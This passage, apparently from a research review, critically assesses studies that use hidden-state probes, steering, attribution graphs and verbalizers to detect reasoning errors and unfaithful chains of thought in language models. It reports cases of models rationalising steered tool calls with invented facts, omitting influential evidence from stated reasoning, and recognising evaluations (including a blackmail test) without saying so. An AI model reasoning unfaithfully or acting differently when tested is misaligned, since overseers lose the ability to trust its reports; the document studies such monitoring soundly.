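A failed trace is a "capability gap" if it is unrecoverable from the start, and a "near miss" if it is still recoverable at the last point tested. The other failed traces start out recoverable and become unrecoverable at some step. Subhnil and colleagues call these PITs, but "derailed" is plainer.

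The labels are approximate. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but the continuations stopped at 4,096, so some problems that seem beyond the model may only need more tokens. The step at which a trace derails is also not necessarily a mistake, because a valid step can lead to a dead end, and a model can make a mistake and recover without the trace derailing.

### What a correctness probe misses

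The study's main probe uses hidden states from two layers, step by step, to estimate the chance that the final answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier based on features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. This lead was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require before crediting the hidden states.

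They count a wrong trace as missed if the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures, 8B model | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed trace | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because the cutoff is 50%. About 83% of the larger model's traces were correct, so a calibrated probe would seldom score a trace below that. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. The cutoff does not affect how the probe ranks the failures. For the larger model, the probe gave a derailed trace a higher score than a near miss in 76% of pairs.

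The gap in miss rates between derailed traces and near misses remained after Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, problem difficulty, answer position and the model's chances at the start. The adjusted gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller.

This may be because the probe partly detects whether the model has settled on an answer, though the study did not test this explanation. In a near miss, the outcome is still open, but by the end of a derailed trace, almost every continuation fails. To the probe, a model that has settled on a wrong answer may look much like one that has settled on the right one.

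But which failures seem easier to see in the hidden states depends on how one trains the probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of the continuations as its targets for incorrect traces. It gave the derailed trace the higher score in only 40% of pairs. They think the new targets caused the reversal, since a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the end. But the two probes also differed in other ways, including whether they could use later parts of the trace, so the targets may not fully explain it.

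Neither probe was designed to separate capability gaps from derailed traces, which a user needs to do when deciding whether to call on a stronger model. Subhnil and colleagues used transcoders for this. A transcoder is a network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward blocks using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier that read these features from one failed trace per problem had an AUROC of 0.72 for the larger model. The best classifier without internal signals, which could use the problem's text, the trace or the token probabilities, scored 0.67.

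The same method applied to ordinary hidden states scored only 0.65, below the output-based classifier. The ranking was the same for the smaller model, where transcoder features scored 0.67, outputs 0.62 and hidden states 0.58. Internal signals can therefore help identify the kind of failure, but the gain over outputs is small, and a user would first have to know that the answer is wrong.

### Finding the step

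Traces tend to derail late, typically about 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that sees only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

The fraction f was fitted on other problems. With 21 steps and f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the correct one, so here the correct step could be anywhere from 13 to 17. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so even a hit narrows the search only to five steps, or roughly 2,000 tokens or more.

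For the smaller model, they trained a probe to identify the failing step after reading the whole trace. It was correct 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging the predictions of five runs beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training set-up, but did not clearly beat it under another. For the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on the continuations' success rates. It was correct 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

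The correctness probe's score drops very little when a trace goes wrong. For the larger model, the score was 0.035 lower at the failing step than at other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps a similar distance through the same trace.

Hidden states may still contain the information despite this result. The pointing probe and the length rule succeeded on different traces about a third of the time, so the probe was not simply copying the rule. A processing error also made the probes read many hidden states from earlier positions than intended. In about half of the traces, the hidden state read for the final step came from a previous step. The labels are also noisy, since of 815 traces labeled as derailed using one set of rollouts, 84 fell into a different category when labeled using another set.

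Searching with rollouts works better but takes more compute. A search that tested an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of the target 80% of the time. That figure is too favourable because the search used the same rollouts that defined the target.

### Detection without repair

Even a signal that cannot locate an error might help correct it, if the model's answer depends on that signal. Yuan and colleagues tested this and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

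Yuan and colleagues trained linear probes to tell right traces from wrong ones, using the last hidden state of complete traces for 100 MATH-500 problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. Using only the first step, the probe scored 0.79, while a word-frequency classifier scored 0.59 on the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them in what it writes.

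The evidence for concealment is weak. The text classifier scored 0.59 on the first step, so it should be compared with the probe's first-step score of 0.79, not with 0.95. Word frequencies are also a poor baseline, especially with so little training data. Subhnil and colleagues' text features did far better on complete traces, though with different models and problems. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval for the probe's first-step score runs from 0.63 to 0.84. A difference between two classifiers shows at most that one found information the other missed.

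The 0.95 is also the best of five results on new problems; those for the other four models were between 0.72 and 0.85. Yuan and colleagues report 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, but that figure comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. The model also got only 33% of the problems right, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A larger model should not do so much worse, so many of its answers may have been cut off or misread. A probe on the last token could easily detect an unfinished trace.

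Problem difficulty may explain much of the rest. To control for it, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both. Wrong traces had higher error scores, by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a difference of d standard deviations implies

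within-problem AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.55 this gives about 0.65, far below the pooled 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. For the one reasoning model they tested, the difference went the wrong way, though it came from only 14 problems and could easily be chance.

### Four interventions that failed

Yuan and colleagues first tried steering. They took the probe's direction for errors, ŵ, scaled to length 1, and subtracted some of it from the hidden state during generation:

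h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's component along ŵ, and larger values reverse it. Across two models and five values of α, the change in accuracy ranged from −6 to +4 points. On 200 problems, the size of the main test set, 4 points would be 8 problems.

They also sampled several answers to each problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. With 12 answers, the share of problems answered correctly was:

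| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The probe's failure at selecting answers suggests that it is weak at comparing attempts, as one would expect if it mostly reads problem difficulty. Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can read a fever but not cure it. Selection requires only a reading, though, and a good thermometer could pick out the one healthy patient among twelve. Because selection leaves the hidden states unchanged, the failure is not evidence about whether the signal has a causal role. The failure is also not general, since Orgad and colleagues' probe worked well for choosing among short answers.

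In the self-correction test, having the model revise every trace lowered accuracy by 3 points, and using the probe to choose between the original and the revision left accuracy unchanged. Even when the model revised only answers the researchers knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. Since perfect detection helped so little, the obstacle must be the model's ability to revise. Sun and colleagues found much the same when they told a model which additions looked suspicious.

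Yuan and colleagues regard activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, as their strongest test. They inserted hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. In the 3-billion-parameter model, fully replacing the hidden states reduced accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the old and new states equally reduced it to 0% and made the text incoherent.

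That result is weak evidence about errors in reasoning. Two traces usually have different words at the same position, so a blend of their hidden states may not correspond to any text the later layers can continue. Blending did more harm than full replacement, which fits this explanation. An intervention that destroys the model's ability to write cannot show whether the information it carried would have helped.

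One variant, subtracting the error direction, did raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved. But all of this model's results in the patching test are multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably only 15 problems, which would mean the model went from 5 right answers to 7. The test is too small to show whether the method works.

Pushing a model's hidden states along a probe's error direction has not reliably improved its reasoning, as Nwadike and colleagues and Miglani and colleagues also found. This does not prove that the direction has no causal role, because it may summarise many different errors that each need a different correction.

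### Tracing an error to a component

Researchers at Meta looked for such specific causes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, checked each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as follows:

1. Replace every feed-forward block with a transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active.
2. At the last token of a step, work backwards from the model's prediction to find which features and input tokens influenced it, and how strongly. The resulting network of influences is an attribution graph.
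3. Keep the parts that account for most of the influence, and summarise them with numbers such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they connect. The summary also includes the probability and entropy of the next-token prediction.
4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is right.

They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear how to judge a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number. They therefore look for a step that is itself mistaken, while Subhnil and colleagues look for the step after which the model can no longer recover.

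| Task | Wrong steps | Attribution graph, AUROC | Best score from output probabilities | Best hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The lead over hidden-state probes is probably exaggerated. Sun and colleagues' probes detected more than 90% of addition errors in another model by reading the hidden state just before the answer. The probes here averaged over the whole step, and on two of the three tasks they did best on the initial token vectors, before the model had computed anything. The lead over output probabilities is more informative, and for arithmetic it held at each of three difficulty levels.

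The graph's shape matters less than the paper's phrase "structural fingerprints" suggests. On arithmetic, removing all the measures of shape and connection lowered AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. On arithmetic, this lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86, so part of the signal comes from carrying out the step. On GSM8K, AUROC was 0.70 either way, so the classifier may be identifying steps that are likely to go wrong rather than faults in the computation itself.

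Errors are so rare that even the arithmetic classifier's flags would mostly be false alarms. At a cutoff that catches 95% of errors, it flags 37% of correct steps. In 10,000 steps it would catch about 114 of 120 errors and flag about 3,700 correct steps, so only 3% of its flags would be right. The classifier also transferred poorly from arithmetic to GSM8K, where it scored 0.57. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation for practical checking and present it as a research tool.

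Unlike a probe, the classifier leads researchers from a flagged step to particular features they can change. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, skipping the last addition. The classifier flagged this step. In the step's graph, Zhao and colleagues found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

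These corrections are direct evidence that changing an internal feature can fix a reasoning error. Yuan and colleagues' general error direction did not do this reliably. But there are only two corrections, and the researchers already knew what the model should have done. Suppressing multiplication would help only when multiplication is the wrong operation. A systematic test would apply the same procedure to many flagged steps and count both the errors it fixes and the correct steps it makes wrong.

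The corrections also don't fully explain the error, because they don't show why the feature behind the model's choice of multiplication was so active at that point. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a related limitation of attribution graphs in general, which is that they measure how strongly one part influences another but don't give the function that connects them.

### Right answers from patched hidden states

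Patching can also produce right answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step. They then asked for the answer alone and replaced the hidden state at the end of this new prompt with one from the written trace, trying every token of the trace and about half of the layers. At least one replacement led to the right answer for more than 99% of problems, and the same was true for most of the traces that had failed.

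This does not show that the failed traces contained the solution. Each problem got well over 2,000 replacements on average, and only one had to succeed. Many replacements also made the model start reasoning again, even though it was told to give only an answer. Llama's patched runs were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full working and 10.8% of the time when they gave only an answer. Hidden states from the first quarter of the trace worked best, although most of the calculation comes later.

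A successful patch may therefore often work by prompting the model to try again. But the content of the hidden state still matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful hidden states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still worked.

A follow-up from November 2026 goes further. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, sorted the hidden states of each trace by whether patching them gave the right answer. If c⁺ is the average of those that did and c⁻ the average of those that did not, the direction for that question is

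d = c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same. They tested this on 25 tasks covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and language:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation along the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
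| Rotation along the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

With a separate direction for each question, the model wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth the length of its step-by-step answers. Llama also solved 64% of the questions it had got wrong with both prompts, and Qwen solved 70% of its own.

However, the method requires the right answer to every question to build its direction. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful hidden states are those that make the model say yes, so their average may do little more than push the model towards that word. The method reached 100% accuracy on true/false expressions with an average of two or three tokens, which fits this explanation.

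Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because the model often has to compute the answer. With the method, Llama wrote short calculations on multi-step sums and got 82% right, compared with 66% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Qwen got 74% with the method and 89% with step-by-step reasoning. These results show that changing one hidden state can redirect a model towards a correct calculation, but not that the model had already identified that calculation as correct.

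Mehrafarin and Konstas's results may also explain why Yuan and colleagues' interventions failed. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed a single hidden state before generation began. When they applied a similar full rotation at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6% for both models. They also found that a probe's weights point in quite a different direction from the average difference between successful and unsuccessful hidden states, with a typical cosine of 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. A probe can use some entries of the hidden state only to cancel noise in others, so its weights may be a poor choice for steering even when it classifies well. But this can't be the only obstacle, because Nwadike and colleagues also steered with average differences and saw no consistent benefit.

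To correct a model in ordinary use, someone would have to find the right direction without knowing the answer. Directions averaged over each task failed even on the questions used to compute them. Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained a model to predict each question's direction from its prompt, but using the predicted directions gave no higher accuracy than asking for the answer alone.

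## Do internal signals reveal what the written reasoning leaves out?

A reasoning trace can leave things out whether or not its answer is right. The model may settle on an answer long before the text gives one, state more confidence than its accuracy justifies, or rely on a document it never mentions. Researchers who look for such omissions in hidden states often train probes to predict the model's own final answer or decision instead of the correct answer, so a probe can be accurate even when the model is wrong.

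A reading of the hidden states reveals an omission only if it adds information that a careful reader could not find in the written reasoning. Showing that the model's behaviour depends on that information requires a further test.

### Answers decoded before the trace gives them

Boppana and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the 198 harder questions in GPQA Diamond. All have four options. At many points in each trace, they predicted which option the model would finally choose, using three methods:

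- An attention probe reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far. It learns how much weight to give each one, averages them with those weights, and converts the average into a probability for each option.
- Forced answering cuts the trace off, makes the model answer at once, and compares the probabilities it gives to the four letters.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model seems to favour. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

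Accuracy depended on reading many tokens. The attention probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, was 88%, compared with 32% for a linear probe on a single token.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the first step, and the monitor matched them later. On GPQA, all three methods predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice poorly at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative" reasoning, but do not mean that the model is deceiving anyone.

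They measure it by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1 and the gap between the two accuracies keeps shrinking, the average difference in slope equals the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. For example, if the probe rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and the monitor from 0.40 to 0.98, the difference is 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40. The last two columns below show what happened when they stopped each trace once the probe was confident enough (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and used its prediction as the answer.

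| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33% | 101% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26% | 98% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about two to one for GPT-OSS-120B. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so they might do worse on GPQA because they transfer badly. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same contrast, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain all of it.

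Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that weaker models need more of their written reasoning. However, the probes for some of these models worked at only a few layers, perhaps because their training was unstable.

Part of the gap between probe and monitor exists because the monitor was told not to work out the right answer itself. Without that instruction, a capable reader could often predict the model's choice on an easy question by solving it. The gap therefore reflects when the text commits to an answer, which is what Boppana and colleagues wanted to measure. It is weaker evidence that the hidden states allow predictions an outsider could not make.

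Their check on whether the probe works out the answer itself is also weak. They trained a second probe on random labels, and it scored near chance on new questions, but any probe trained that way would, however much computation it did. Forced answering is better evidence that the answer is available early, because the model produces it without a probe. This check is also output-based and requires only the ability to edit the trace and see token probabilities.

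### Whether the remaining reasoning was idle

Even when an observer can predict the final answer early, the model may use the rest of the trace to check that answer, and a check is useful even if it usually changes nothing. On MMLU-Redux, stopping early reduced accuracy by about 3% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Those losses may include both mistakes by the probe and corrections the model would have made if it had continued.

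One of the paper's examples shows such a correction. Asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option reached 90%. At step 38 the reasoning reached the difference between the versions, and the model changed its answer. In another example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, and the model went through all four options three times without changing its choice. Someone who saw only that the probe's confidence had reached 90% could not have told which trace would end in a correction.

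Boppana and colleagues also examined moments where the text changes course, such as "wait" or a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The difference is about two to one, so the abstract overstates it by saying that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly 15% of them fell in the traces where confidence stayed high.

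The timing is even less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the model was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, and changing the window length or jump size altered the results substantially. A phrase like "wait" is therefore some evidence of uncertainty in the trace as a whole, but it doesn't reliably indicate when the model's prediction changes.

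### Stated confidence and undisclosed evidence

Forecasting is a useful test of openness because a forecaster should report how sure it is and which evidence it used. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. The model typically receives five articles with each question, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether its answers would prove right, and repeated the test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

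| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe is better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Answers given with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. Someone with the probe's training labels could correct much of this overconfidence without reading any hidden states, by using a table that replaces 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. Sarfati and colleagues corrected one model's stated confidence this way in a separate test on competition maths. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly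 lower than the probe's 0.143, but the probe ranked answers better than any output-based score they tried.

They conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The results for the Eternis model do not support this, because the probe and the stated confidence had equal AUROCs and the probe found no information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked. The evidence is better for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher after they removed traces in which the model had already stated a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference after a similar correction was 0.055, with an interval that included zero. These comparisons pool different questions, so they may mostly reflect which questions are hard. The same applies to the gap that Yuan and colleagues reported between probes and stated confidence.

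To find undisclosed influences, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and reran the Eternis model. They averaged its stated probability over three runs with and without the article, and checked whether the wording of the reasoning changed more than it does between repeated runs. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording changed no more than it does between repeated runs, and they count these cases as hidden influence.

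Some of these cases may involve no influence. Suppose the stated probability varies between runs on the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it would exceed 0.05 more than half the time even if no article were removed. These chance differences would look the same as hidden influence, because the forecast would change while the reasoning stayed the same. The measure of wording could also miss a small but important change in the argument, because it counts shared words and character sequences.

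The probe's output tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the wording did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (a figure that also covers a second experiment) compared with 0.22. In 78.5% of the 107 cases above, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, but the model's output already included the changed probability. The output omitted the article's role, and the probe's single score cannot identify the article.

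The second experiment added a fabricated article to each of 489 prompts. The model was misled and cited the article on 81.2% of the questions, and it was misled without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Its written reasoning was therefore a good guide to whether a planted article had influenced its answer. The rate of hidden influence was much higher in the experiment that removed real articles, but the two experiments define that rate differently.

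### Forecasts and decisions made before reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also had a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. It gave the same answer it most often reached with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56 to 64% of the questions in two sets from another news source. Its stated confidence was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 points.

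Reasoning added little to accuracy here, but it changed the answer on about a third of the questions. Most of the errors seem to come from missing knowledge. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually absent from the model's leading candidates, and reasoning corrected only 4% of these errors. The result may not apply to mathematics or programming, where a model can work out an answer it does not already have.

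*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply directly. It tests two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of tool-use problems. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and problem set, and above 0.95 in three. The probes' accuracy fell noticeably about 5% of the way into the trace but was close to perfect by the end.

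A high AUROC before reasoning is less surprising when the prompt largely determines the decision. If some problems offer no suitable tool, for example, a classifier that read only the prompt might also predict many decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also tried to change the decision by steering. They took the difference between the average hidden state before tool calls and the average before direct replies, then added this vector to induce a call or subtracted it to prevent one. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting for each model and dataset.

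| Model and problems | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the tool-call vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so the steering was still active when the model made its final choice. The flips therefore show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was fixed before reasoning began.

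One of their own results suggests that the decision is often not yet fixed when the reasoning begins. The same steering induced tool calls in 62% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases with reasoning on, but in only 29% with it off. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, turning it on should not have made that choice so much easier to change.

The steered traces often justified the new decision with invented facts. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model produced reasoning for setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the changes in behaviour and agreed on 58 of the induced calls in Qwen3-4B's When2Call traces. They classified 53 of these as relying on unsupported facts and the other five as disregarding an obstacle the model had acknowledged.

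This is good evidence that a trace can rationalise an influence it does not mention, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary traces do so. The researchers were pushing the model towards calls it had originally declined, often with good reason, so there may have been no honest argument for the new decision.

### Turning a hidden state into a description

A probe can only answer the question it was trained on. Two methods from Anthropic return words instead, which allows researchers to notice things they had not thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to pass a hidden state through ordinary language:

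1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the model, reads the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

If h is the original hidden state, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average hidden state, the quality of a reconstruction is

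variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Before this training, both copies learn from text summaries written by another model, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and keeps the descriptions readable. This training then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, but no step rewards a description for being true.

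In one case, researchers rigged Claude Opus 4.6's code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account.

The most systematic test examined whether the model represents that it is being evaluated, even when it does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the share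 of transcripts flagged, and steering it away lowered the share. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

These results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something real, but the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and might be guessing. It might infer from traces of a benchmark's style in the hidden state that this is a test, even if the original model never made that inference. Realistic rewriting would reduce such guesses too, so its effect does not rule out this explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could describe things that the hidden state does not encode.

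The method also misses some cases where the model recognizes a test. When the model was tested for whether it would resort to blackmail, it openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not refer to a test. The rates are also uncalibrated, because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If 1% of descriptions wrongly referred to a test, and such errors were independent, about 39% of transcripts would be flagged.

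Many of the details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Anyone can check claims about the input against the text, but there is no such record of what the model was thinking, so researchers have to test claims about that by changing something and predicting the effect.

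Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were garbled.

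### Words a hidden state makes more likely

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method that needs no second language model. It builds on the idea behind Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio, which applies the model's output matrix directly to earlier layers. Applying the matrix directly works poorly there because those layers represent information differently from the last one.

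The new method, called the Jacobian lens, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the hidden state at token t affects the last layer's hidden states at that token and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J₍ℓ₎ = average of ∂h₍final, t′₎ / ∂h₍ℓ, t₎, for t′ ≥ t

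lens(h₍ℓ₎) = softmax(W · norm(J₍ℓ₎ · h₍ℓ₎))

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the hidden state would tend to make the model write, now or later, in an average context.

For example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven" in later layers, though none of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

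Causal tests support the lens's readings. When the model had silently chosen a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component of the hidden state along the "Soccer" direction with one along the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". They then split the internal representations of many concepts into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so 5% of the time.

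These experiments show that the lens can find concepts the model is able to report, but the words it lists don't show what the model concluded. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they did not mention it. A monitor that found "bribe" or "wrong" in a trace could not determine from the word alone whether the model accepted the idea, rejected it or had only read about it.

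The model may also use information that the lens doesn't show. In one experiment, it correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Detecting unfaithful traces

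Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens to detect unfaithful reasoning. They divide each trace into five parts and, at each layer, average the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses within each part. They then compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find the tokens whose lens directions best match the difference between the two. A linear classifier labels a new trace based on how strongly its hidden states align with those directions and how that alignment changes across layers and over the trace.

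The detector was tested on 1,016 traces from the BonaFide benchmark and 1,304 from the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector averaged 0.749 using hidden states from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644.

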